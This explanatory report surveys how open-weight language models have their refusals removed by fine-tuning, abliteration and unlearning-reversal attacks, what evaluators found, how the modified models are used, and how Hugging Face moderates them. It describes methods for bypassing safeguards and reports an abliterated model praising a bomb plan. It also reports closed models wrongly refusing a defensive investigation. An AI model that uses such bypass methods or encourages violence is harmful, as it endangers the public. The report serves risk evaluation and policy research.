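Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before releasing it. They point out that developers had usually estimated the risk of an open-weight release from how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates measure only the released version, which a determined attacker would modify.

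The evaluators called their approach malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Few people who post uncensored models have anything like these resources.

The researchers made several versions of the larger gpt-oss model. For the first, they only removed the refusals, using further training that rewarded the model for complying. It then refused almost no unsafe requests and did about as well as before on GPQA, a difficult science exam. They trained other versions further in biology or hacking. For biology, they trained the model to do research with a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including ones that involve finding errors in laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles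 in which the solver breaks into a program or decodes something to find a hidden piece of text.

OpenAI wanted to know whether any version of gpt-oss would reach "High" in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. That is hard to measure directly, so the researchers compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High in biology and cybersecurity. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals.

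Removing refusals made the biggest difference on a set of long-form questions about biological threats. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

The other three biology tests used mostly harmless laboratory questions, which the released model rarely refused. The modified version scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical know-how and lower than o3 on everything else. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even though it had been trained to do this.

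Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using a browser. Someone who did only those two things would therefore probably get much of the benefit without spending millions.

Training barely improved the model's hacking. The released gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals couldn't raise its scores. The extra practice raised its score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error, and every version did worse than o3. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from problems such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon, rather than from gaps in security knowledge.

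The researchers also considered attackers who keep trying, and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That may be practical for someone searching source code for flaws on their own computer, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities already available from open-weight models, and this contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The modified version was generally better at biology than DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, but on most tests at least one of them came close. The exception was a new troubleshooting test based on laboratory protocols that can't be found online, where even the unmodified gpt-oss clearly beat the other three models.

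The comparison was uneven because OpenAI didn't give the other companies' models the same training. Those models might have improved just as much with it, so gpt-oss may have added even less than the results suggest. For the same reason, the study doesn't show how dangerous somebody could make DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen.

### Limits and outside review

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why an attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. Their training sets were fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only simple tools, although other researchers have had better results with more elaborate ones. They also didn't teach it the dangerous material that OpenAI filtered out of the model's original training data.

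OpenAI had also roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI trained without this reduction, so halving the data seems to have had little effect. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering suppressed dangerous knowledge. The two results are compatible, because a model can still learn a subject from half of the material.

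Another problem is that the study mostly compares gpt-oss with models that were already available. If every developer does this, a series of releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level, even if no single release looked important. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more biology tests with OpenAI. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on these, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. This is a little less reassuring than OpenAI's own tests, where o3 was usually ahead. The paper thanks SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang for feedback, but its main text doesn't say what they recommended or whether they agreed with the release.

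### The case for tampering with models

OpenAI's test is an example of model tampering, in which evaluators change a model's weights or internal activity instead of only writing prompts. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues argue that model tampering should be a normal part of evaluation. They compare it to safety engineering, where designers make a building able to bear several times its expected load.

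They give two reasons for testing modified models as well as writing prompts. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can tamper with it, so evaluators who only write prompts leave out a realistic threat. Prompts also show only the worst behaviour that an evaluator managed to produce, and somebody else may later find a prompt that produces something worse.

Their main experiment tested eight methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to remove a model's knowledge of a subject. They applied each method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, to remove knowledge of dangerous biology. They then tried to recover that knowledge with five attacks that used only prompts and six that tampered with the model.

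The original model answered 70% of the multiple-choice biology questions correctly. After unlearning, the best model from each method scored between 24% and 32%, which is close to guessing. Prompt attacks raised this to at most 39%, but tampering with the model raised it to between 57% and 71% for seven of the eight unlearning methods. An evaluator who used only prompts would have concluded that the dangerous knowledge was mostly gone, even though a few changes to the model could restore most or all of it.

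The retraining attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 weight updates, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 10,000 updates. The two studies used different models and tests, but the gap is large enough to suggest that unlearning mostly hides knowledge that filtering prevents a model from acquiring.

The eighth method was TAR, the tamper-resistant training that later failed against abliteration. It held up well here, and tampering raised its score only to 36%. But the TAR model's writing was often not fluent, and it scored 0.12 out of 1 on a conversation test, compared with 0.78 for the original, so few people would want to use it.

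Tampering with a model can also help evaluators estimate its vulnerability to prompts that nobody has written yet. On 64 of 65 models, the better of two retraining attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) then contributed a private attack that most of the research team couldn't see, and the pattern held for 60 of the 65 models. A developer could therefore also use tampering to get a cautious estimate of how a closed model might fail.

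All the models came from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so Che and colleagues warn that other models may behave differently. Most of the evidence also concerns unlearning. The researchers repeated the experiment on nine models, most trained to refuse harmful requests, and found that tampering worked on all the safety training they tested. But nine models were too few to show whether tampering reliably predicts which prompts will work.

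### What other developers have published

Meta reported red-teaming Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release, with testers trying to provoke harmful behaviour, but according to Che and colleagues this did not include tampering. Wallace and colleagues cite the Llama 3 report and Google's Gemma report as examples of developers estimating harm from how often a model refuses. Those refusal rates don't apply to uncensored versions.

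Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism wrote in July 2026 that he knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had tried to remove its safeguards and published the results. OpenAI had done this for gpt-oss, using retraining to remove the model's refusals, so Hadley overlooked that test unless he meant only abliteration. If he is otherwise right, neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek had published such a test for Qwen or DeepSeek models by then.

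Testing by other developers provides a little of the missing evidence. OpenAI included DeepSeek R1-0528 and Qwen 3 Thinking in its biology comparison, and when other developers' models refused the long-form questions, it used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get answers. The resulting scores are a better guide to what an uncensored version can do than scores that count each refusal as a failure. They may still be too low, because a jailbroken answer may be worse than what the model could produce without refusals.

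Z.ai published even less about the safety of GLM-5.2, which it released in June 2026. CAISI notes that the company reported no results of its own for hacking ability, safeguards, or resistance to agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document take control of a model working on a task.

### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but said it would withhold the weights for about two weeks while it completed security assessments and strengthened the model's safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese company had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying an open release.

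Axios reports that during the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. Z.ai also said that only verified users would get the model's most sensitive cybersecurity functions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the two weeks as a safety evaluation with these vetted partners. None of these accounts covers what the partners tested or found, or whether anyone tried to remove the model's refusals.

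The company did publish detailed results on what the model can do. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. On one test, the model produced 130 working exploits within six hours, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2. But as of early September, the card gave no refusal rates or other safety results.

The card also confirms that Z.ai's ExploitBench score gives credit for each exploit stage the model completes, which helps explain why the score is so much higher than Anthropic's.

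The delay gave Z.ai time to improve its safeguards, but most of the measures it described work only on its own service. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after it published the weights. A two-week delay would therefore do the most good if the company used it to find out what the model can do without refusals, or to help others fix vulnerable software before the release.

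Z.ai's hacking scores for GLM-5.3 are probably close to what an uncensored version would achieve, because the official version refused nothing in Irregular's tests, as described by Help Net Security.

### What the government institutes tested

In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI says that it left every model's built-in safeguards active and tested no version with them removed. Two related evaluations are AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3.

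The table shows how often open-weight models refused in hacking tests. The tests by OpenAI and Irregular are included for comparison.

| Model | Evaluator | Did the evaluator remove refusals? | Refusals during hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Yes, in some versions | None, even before the change |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | No | None on 10 exploit tasks |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | No | Occasional |
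| Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI | No | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks |
| GLM-5.3 | Irregular | No | None |

Refusals evidently had little effect on these hacking scores, so the scores should be a reasonable guide to versions without refusals. The models may not have recognised the tasks as harmful. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, but it never refused to develop an exploit when CAISI presented the work as a technical task.

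The institutes ran the closed American models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with their system-level safeguards switched off to reduce refusals and measure the most the models could do. This also made the comparison with open-weight models fairer, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without external filters. If the American models had kept their filters, they might have scored lower because a filter blocked them rather than because they were less capable.

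But the comparison doesn't show what an ordinary user can get from each model. The public can't use the American models without their filters, while anyone with the right hardware can run GLM-5.2 as CAISI did. For its separate safeguard tests, CAISI therefore turned the American models' filters back on and left the open-weight models without any.

### Hacking results

GLM-5.2 scored 21% of the available points on CAISI's version of ExploitBench, compared with 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. On short hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a long simulated attack, AISI found that it performed about as well as a model released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025, the gap between open-weight and closed models was six to ten months.

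AISI dealt with DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. Retrying works when a model refuses only some of the time, but it would fail with one that always refuses a certain kind of request, as Carleo and colleagues found with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, and says its results therefore probably underestimate their capabilities slightly. Two members of the team behind the tampering study worked at AISI, so the institute presumably has the expertise to test modified versions.

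The joint evaluation of Kimi K3 came out on 23 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights, so the results could still have influenced the release. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same assessment. It did not gain full control of the target program in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

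UK AISI and CAISI take this as evidence that the model can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. The institutes ran only a limited set of tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model.

CAISI has evaluated DeepSeek models since at least 2025 (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, 2025). In the GLM-5.2 assessment, it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve 32% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, compared with 39% for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro also kept its built-in refusals in that assessment.

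The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind leading American systems in cybersecurity. If CAISI used the same settings as for GLM-5.2, this estimate also applies to a version with its refusals in place.

### Biology is a different matter

The government evaluations provide much less information about biology. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a set of sensitive biological questions and found that the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the assessment doesn't show how much GLM-5.2 could help somebody make a biological weapon.

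GLM-5.2 was also tested on general science exams, which include some biology, and scored about as well as the leading American models on one of them. These exams measure broad scientific knowledge but don't test the practical steps in creating a biological threat. AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

This leaves a gap where removing refusals could matter most. OpenAI's model refused none of the hacking tasks, but it refused the long-form questions about biological threats and scored zero on them. To estimate how well an uncensored GLM-5.2 could answer such questions, evaluators would have to remove its refusals or otherwise bypass them, then check the answers for accuracy.

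### Should developers test abliteration before release?

Hadley proposes that any developer of a highly capable open-weight model should try to remove the model's safeguards before releasing it and publish the results. If the attempt succeeds, he says, the developer may have to restrict or cancel the release. He thinks a competent team could settle the question for a given model in a few weeks.

One objection is that nearly every open-weight model would fail. Hadley himself thinks people can probably remove the safeguards from all of them, and the abliteration of GLM-5.3 and the weak record of published defences mostly support him. If developers could release only models that passed, they would have to stop releasing almost all open-weight models, including small ones that could do little harm.

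Hadley's proposal avoids this by also considering what the model can do, so a weak model could fail the abliteration test and still be released. But if almost every model fails that test, the release decision depends mostly on the capability result. OpenAI's approach is more useful here because OpenAI assumed that someone would remove the refusals and measured what the model could do without them.

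Publishing the results of abliteration tests could still be worthwhile. They would show how much work it takes to remove a model's refusals and how much of its ability survives, which would help in estimating how many people could do it. Developers would also have a reason to improve their defences, because customers and governments could compare results. The tests need not be expensive, since Anthropic's abliteration of GLM-5.3 cost very little by the standards of a company that can train such a model.

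A developer could make its model look more resistant than it is by trying only a weak method. Young's results for the newer Gemma model illustrate this risk. The test would therefore need several methods, chosen and preferably carried out by people outside the company.

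## What are the modified models used for?

Most of the visible uses of uncensored models are general chat, sexual role-play and hacking tools. The evidence of serious harm is limited to some services aimed at criminals, a chatbot sold by a self-described Nazi, and a few claims in online forums. Private use leaves much less evidence. WXXI News points out that people can run these models on their own computers without an internet connection, and that the developers can't see what anyone asks.

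Download figures don't show what people use the models for. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the automated abliteration tool, told the Financial Times that people had made more than 3,500 models with it and that these had been downloaded over 13 million times, according to The Insider's Russian summary of the story. Someone who downloads a model may use it to commit fraud, to write fiction, or not at all. Researchers have therefore studied public evidence of use, such as model descriptions, software built on the models, and advertisements.

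### What uploaders advertise

Lin and colleagues searched the tags and descriptions of the 11,598 models on their list for words that indicate a purpose. They found such words for 97% of the models. When they checked 100 models by hand, the results were right for 93.

| Advertised purpose | Models |
|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 |
| Sexual or other adult role-play | 3,446 |
| Sexual content | 2,411 |
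| Adult storytelling | 2,369 |
| Violent content | 832 |
| Unrestricted programming | 807 |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 |
| Hateful and insulting speech | 238 |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 |

About a quarter of the models appear in more than one row. Most of the models are compressed copies, so a popular role-play model may be counted many times. Even so, sex and fiction are clearly more common purposes than hacking, which uploaders mention for fewer than 4% of the models. Lin and colleagues call all ten purposes "malicious functionalities", a label that is hard to justify for medical advice.

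### Applications on GitHub

10a Labs searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for the names of uncensored models and related terms. It collected 44,705 candidates and kept 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots make up 37% of these, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing software 16%. The rest include programming tools and 92 applications for sexual role-play or stories.

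Most of these applications probably have few users. They average about seven stars on GitHub, where users give stars to projects they like or want to find again. More than a third of the roughly 11,600 total stars went to the 109 applications built on one prolific producer's models. But 110 applications connect to the messaging service Telegram, where people can use a model without installing anything.

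People published about 30 new applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The growth began before the automated abliteration tool came out. 10a Labs links it instead to Ollama, which made uncensored models easier to install.

10a Labs judged 411 of the applications (25%) to be explicitly malicious, meaning designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It called the other 1,232 (75%) ambiguous because they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. It reports no harmless category, so a program that summarises contracts counts as ambiguous if it runs on an uncensored model. The ambiguous label is therefore not a reason to suspect an application.

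The 25% figure is also uncertain because, as with its model counts, 10a Labs used a language model's labels without checking them by hand. GPT-5 was good at recognising refusals in the Drexel test, which are visible in the answers, but code often doesn't show what its author intended. For example, a program that looks for weaknesses in a network works the same way whether or not its user has permission.

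Descriptions can also mislead. One GitHub account offers a "master hacker" chatbot and an "advanced malware generator". Both are ordinary applications that add special instructions and an interface to a downloaded model. A classifier would reasonably label them malicious, but the names don't show whether the malware works or anyone has used it.

Lin and colleagues used human reviewers and got a very different result. Two security professionals spent seven days reading 1,045 GitHub repositories and found 229 applications that used uncensored models. They judged most of these applications benign and 14 (6%) malicious. Eleven of the 14 were for sexual role-play and three were for sexual stories.

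The gap between 6% and 25% doesn't measure the automatic classifier's error, because the two studies used different search terms and covered different periods. The human reviewers weren't lenient, though, since they counted sexual role-play as malicious.

One of the 14 applications imitates Adolf Hitler. Its maker retrained a very small model on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. The original was a base model, so it had no refusals to remove. In a test, the retrained model answered nearly all of 192 hateful prompts.

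### Commercial and criminal services

Lin and colleagues started with 853 applications that advertised uncensored services in seven online directories, and narrowed these to 188 that seemed to offer uncensored text. Because websites that sell access to a chatbot rarely say which model it runs on, the researchers looked for model names on the services' settings pages, in users' discussions and in the websites' network traffic.

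These methods identified the models behind 65 services. In 52 of them, at least one model was on the researchers' list of uncensored models. The evidence for 30 of these 52 came from network traffic.

Of the 52 services, 37 offered sexual role-play, 15 uncensored chat, 10 help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 sexual stories. Some offered more than one of these. Sexual role-play is legal in many countries if it involves only adults, although the study's title refers to cybercrime. About 71% of the services charged for access, and 25 used models whose licences prohibit commercial use.

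The most serious case in the study is Muah.AI, a role-play service with more than 14,000 active users and subscriptions from $19.99 to $99.99 a month. Earlier reporting had found that users wrote role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse. The service prohibits such prompts and has begun removing them, but some users disguise them. Discussions among its users revealed that the service had renamed two uncensored models, hiding their origin.

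Muah.AI's more expensive subscriptions also include mainstream models such as GPT-4o. Of the 52 services, 37 offered at least one closed model or one with its safety training intact. So even when a service uses an uncensored model, a different model may have produced a particular harmful conversation.

Lin and colleagues also searched three underground forums and found 32 relevant listings among 16,106. Twenty promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to set up an uncensored model at home instead of paying for a criminal service. Promoters claimed that some of the applications, including WormGPT, ran on GPT-J, one of the earliest models on the study's list.

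*Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) describes a newer service, Luciferus. The seller claims to have his own model with 120 billion parameters. The security company Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that the service actually runs on Qwen. When Sophos researchers used the cheapest subscription to ask for a simple program for controlling someone else's computer, the service supplied the code. They didn't run it, so the test shows only that the service will write malware, not whether the malware works.

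Other services advertised as uncensored don't use a modified model. In *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, Todd reports that Kriminal.ai, a chatbot marketed to cybercriminals, resells jailbroken access to Grok, xAI's closed model. Counting every criminal chatbot as a use of open-weight models would therefore overstate the role of these models.

### Individual cases

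WXXI News, which carried an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, describes three cases:

- Several accounts on X said that they had made pornography with abliterated models.
- A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a Trump Tower. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit group, found the message.
- A user of a cybercrime forum asked how to get around a model's safeguards in order to make scam calls, and another user recommended the automated abliteration tool. The security company Alice found the exchange.

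None of these cases confirms that a modified model helped someone commit a crime. The first two are people's own claims, and the third is only a recommendation. The chat-room member may have used a jailbroken chatbot or invented the story.

A fourth case is better established. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that a self-identified Nazi removed a model's safeguards, gave it a persona and sold access for $14.88, a price that contains a neo-Nazi code. Tech Against Terrorism found that the chatbot answered questions about explosives and biological toxins. The case shows that an extremist distributed such a model, but not that a customer used it to plan violence. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that Tech Against Terrorism found no other evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models.

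Ordinary chatbots appear in many more cases. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, from Digital Public Square, mentions a gunman who allegedly planned a shooting with ChatGPT, and attacks in Florida and in Pirkkala, Finland, whose perpetrators may also have used AI. In his CTC Sentinel article *Guardrails Under Test*, Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism counts more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an assistant, involving at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. The count covers AI of every kind, so it isn't evidence about modified models.

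The difference is partly because more people use ordinary chatbots, and investigators can more easily find out about that use. A company such as OpenAI may have records of a suspect's conversations, while someone who runs a model at home can delete their own records. Hadley adds that prosecutions concern conduct from months or years earlier. Most of the modified models are recent, so any cases that involve them may not have reached court yet.

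### Legitimate uses

People who defend uncensored models most often mention security testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Ordinary models may refuse to help with this. According to SC Media, the co-founder of Abliteration.ai, which sells access to modified models, told TechCrunch that defenders need to imitate attackers to keep up with them. Some security firms find the models valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to train existing models for the purpose.

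Noam Schwartz, who runs Alice, accepts that the models have legitimate uses in cybersecurity research and in catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, told NPR that police might use one to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Both work for organisations that warn about the models, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate these benefits, but neither gave an example of a police force or company that had used the models in these ways.

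Researchers use modified models to write examples of harmful content, which are needed for software that detects it and which ordinary models often refuse to produce. Lin and colleagues compiled the answers from the uncensored models they had tested into a dataset for other researchers. Carleo and colleagues used abliterated models to write insecure programs for training software that finds security flaws.

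Fiction is another common use, judging by how many models uploaders advertise for stories and role-play. A writer may need to portray a convincing murderer or write an explicit scene, and a model that keeps refusing or moralising is little help. Some users want abusive material, as the Muah.AI case shows, and a model without refusals will also write that.

Uncensored models also make fewer mistaken refusals. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful", and gave an example. After OpenAI's agents hacked its servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, which misclassified the work as an attack and refused. It then used Chinese open-weight models. The example is good evidence that refusals can hinder defenders, but Jernite didn't say that anyone had modified the open-weight models, so it doesn't show that the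 company needed an abliterated one.

### Are they only tools?

Weidmann compares AI models to search engines. He told NPR that criminal use is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools", and told Stokel-Walker that abliteration merely turns a model into "an answering machine". The comparison works for factual questions but is weaker for requests for malware or scam-call scripts, because a model helps write them, while a search engine finds existing pages.

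Hunter worries more about the models encouraging people than about the information they provide. He described abliterated models that cheerfully praised a user's idea of building a bomb, and fears what this might do to someone with no other social contact. When Tech Against Terrorism asked an abliterated Llama model about setting up a fake charity for a terrorist group, it replied, "A clever and concerning plan!" Search engines don't encourage users like this, but ordinary chatbots sometimes do, and parents have accused them of encouraging children to harm themselves.

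Weidmann also objects that a few companies decide what their models will discuss, which he says creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He fears that the powerful will keep unrestricted models for themselves and that this will make their position permanent.

This argument has some basis, since the British and American testing institutes can use closed models with the filters switched off, and Anthropic gives only vetted users access to Mythos Preview. But uncensored open-weight models give the public only part of that access, because they are usually less capable and the largest ones need very expensive hardware. The argument is also more persuasive for political opinions or lawful erotica than for nerve agents, where a refusal protects people other than the user.

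Critics reply that the main problem is distribution. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he objects to offering already modified copies to everyone. He calls Hugging Face "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, argues that any teenager can now download a modified model and get instructions for a pipe bomb. Orr co-founded Alice, which sells protection against AI misuse.

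These copies are openly available on Hugging Face and GitHub. WYSU (2026), in its version of the NPR story, points out that these sites are not black markets, though a congressman who had seen a demonstration described the software as available on "kind of the black market".

With the automated tool, the critics' distinction between making a modified model and downloading one matters less. According to The Insider, Financial Times journalists used the tool to remove a Meta model's safeguards in under ten minutes. Downloading a finished copy of a small model therefore saves a capable person very little effort. It helps people more if they couldn't use the tool themselves, or if they want a very large model, which costs far more to modify.

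Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 study made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn". Tech Against Terrorism wants governments to treat the circulation of these models as a major national-security concern, but CBS News reports that it isn't asking for an end to open-weight releases.

### Is the information already online?

In Hadley's pilot, about a third of the answers gave real help beyond web searches. This is evidence against a common defence of uncensored models, that they only repeat what anyone could find with a search engine. But nearly all the models in the pilot still had their safeguards, so the result mostly concerns language models in general.

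The pilot also graded written answers without observing people trying to use them. An answer can give more information than a search result but still not provide the practical skill an attacker lacks.

Attackers can also use ordinary models. Tech Against Terrorism gave Llama 3.1 8B a safety score of 97 out of 100, and an abliterated version about 3. But three in five of the more than 130 models it tested failed, and unmodified open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones. Someone who gets a refusal from one model may therefore get an answer from another without looking for an abliterated copy.

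People also disagree about how much information matters to attackers. Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that a lack of capability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motive. If so, even modest help could be dangerous. Sceptics whom Hadley cites expect AI to make terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. They note that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, simple technology.

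Hadley agrees with most of this but thinks it makes abliterated models more worrying. A model on a private computer is cheap and easy to use, and no company can watch the user or close the account. This is true of small models, but hardly of the largest ones. It also doesn't show that terrorists have adopted the technology, only that it would suit them, and Hadley himself says organisations are slow to adopt AI.

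He puts more weight on people who radicalise themselves online. Over a long conversation, a model might help such a person choose a target or overcome a doubt without revealing anything secret. The pilot used only single questions, so it couldn't measure that.

For many crimes, the harm lies in what the model produces, even if it reveals nothing that isn't already online. A fraudster, for example, already knows what a phishing message is and wants one written for a particular victim. The Financial Times found that a Gemma model without safeguards wrote descriptions of child sexual abuse and code for stealing credit card data.

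## How does Hugging Face moderate them?

Hugging Face leaves most uncensored models online. Its rules on restricted content don't mention removing a model's refusals, and the company depends largely on users to report repositories that break the rules. In October 2026, it took down an abliterated model whose maker had advertised it for cyberattacks. Similar models stayed up, and the company hasn't explained why.

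Such models are easy to find, but it is hard to decide which of them, if any, to remove. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or with the name of the popular removal tool, according to Stokel-Walker.

### What the content policy prohibits

Hugging Face's current policy is dated 10 April 2025 and applies to everything users upload, including models, datasets and comments. Two of its security rules come closest to addressing uncensored models. They prohibit "content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". Both quotations come from ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, part of an online archive of companies' terms.

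These rules appear under the same heading as bans on spam, cryptocurrency mining and rewarding people for "likes". Hugging Face may therefore have written them mainly to protect its site and users from harmful files, rather than to address models that write malware on request. But models are also content under the policy, so the company can apply the rules to them.

Other rules prohibit harmful or abusive content, including hate speech, harassment, terrorist content, sexual content created without explicit consent, and any sexual content involving minors, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. Someone who trains a model to produce racist abuse could be breaking the rule against hate speech. It is harder to tell whether these rules cover an abliterated model, because it may produce any of this material if asked but also answers ordinary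 questions. The list also includes "content that harms individuals or groups", which is broad enough to cover almost anything the company wants to remove.

Another clause requires users, whatever the purpose of their upload, to first take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that someone could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or "pro-terror material". Removing a model's refusals is nearly the opposite of such a step. The summary in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* applies this duty to all users, but its index describes it as a duty of Australian users. The index is probably right, since "pro-terror material" is a term from Australian online-safety rules. The clause wouldn't cover hacking or fraud, and Hugging Face isn't known to have used it against a text model.

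Hugging Face may also act against kinds of content that its policy doesn't list if progress in machine learning creates new problems, under a clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*. Its terms of service let it remove any content at any time, without a set standard or prior notice, according to ConductAtlas' *Content Removal and Account Termination at Sole Discretion*. The company could therefore remove every abliterated model without changing its policy, but it has chosen not to.

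### What a model is designed for and what it will do

On a narrow reading, the first security rule allows an ordinary Qwen model whose refusals have been removed and whose card says only "uncensored". The model will write malware on request, to the extent that it can, but it will also write love stories and explain medical test results. Its maker designed it to answer everything rather than specifically to break into computers.

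The rule on malicious code doesn't contain the word "designed", but that may not make it stricter. It covers content that "attempts" to generate such code, and a model does nothing until somebody prompts it. The rule could be read as covering a model that readily writes ransomware, or equally as covering only programs that produce viruses when they run.

In practice, moderators have to judge a model's purpose from its name, its card and perhaps its training data. They could therefore treat two identical files differently because only one uploader wrote "for offensive cyber". Uploaders would then have a reason to choose blander names, which would make the models harder for researchers to find without making them less capable.

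A rule based on what a model will do would also apply to many official releases. The official versions of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, for example, attempted attacks when evaluators tested them. If Hugging Face banned every model that will attempt an exploit, it would have to remove some of the best-known models on the site.

Hugging Face could instead prohibit removing refusals. This would be fairly easy to enforce against models labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated", but it would also remove versions made for fiction, research or authorised security testing. The company would have to decide whether to ban small models that can't do much harm, and models like R1 1776, which Perplexity retrained to answer political questions.

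### What happens after a report

A logged-in user can report a repository from a menu on its page. The user selects an ethical issue, a legal issue, "not working" or "other", and describes the problem. This opens a public discussion on the repository's page, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. Reports about individual comments go to the company's moderation team instead.

Hugging Face expects the uploader to respond first to a report. In its 2023 *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, the company asks repository owners to make reasonable efforts to deal with reports, especially when the person reporting has explained the problem. Other users can join the discussion. Staff can also act, and the newsletter describes their approach as case by case.

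Hugging Face's mildest measure is to ask the uploader for changes. It can also make a repository less visible in its trending list and feeds, or add the label "Not For All Audiences". The label shows visitors a warning, which they can click through or turn off permanently in their settings. The label is meant to spare people violent or sexual content they didn't ask to see, so it does little about a model that helps with hacking.

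When users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers asking the uploader to gate it or make it private. Gating slows casual visitors and gives the uploader a record of who downloaded the model. But there's little reason to expect strict checks from an uploader who removed the model's refusals. Hugging Face's strongest measures are disabling or removing the content and suspending or terminating the account.

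An uploader who disagrees with a decision can complain to Hugging Face's legal department. If that fails, the uploader can go to an out-of-court dispute body certified under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and Hugging Face promises to take part in good faith, according to ConductAtlas. It is less clear what someone can do if Hugging Face leaves a reported model online.

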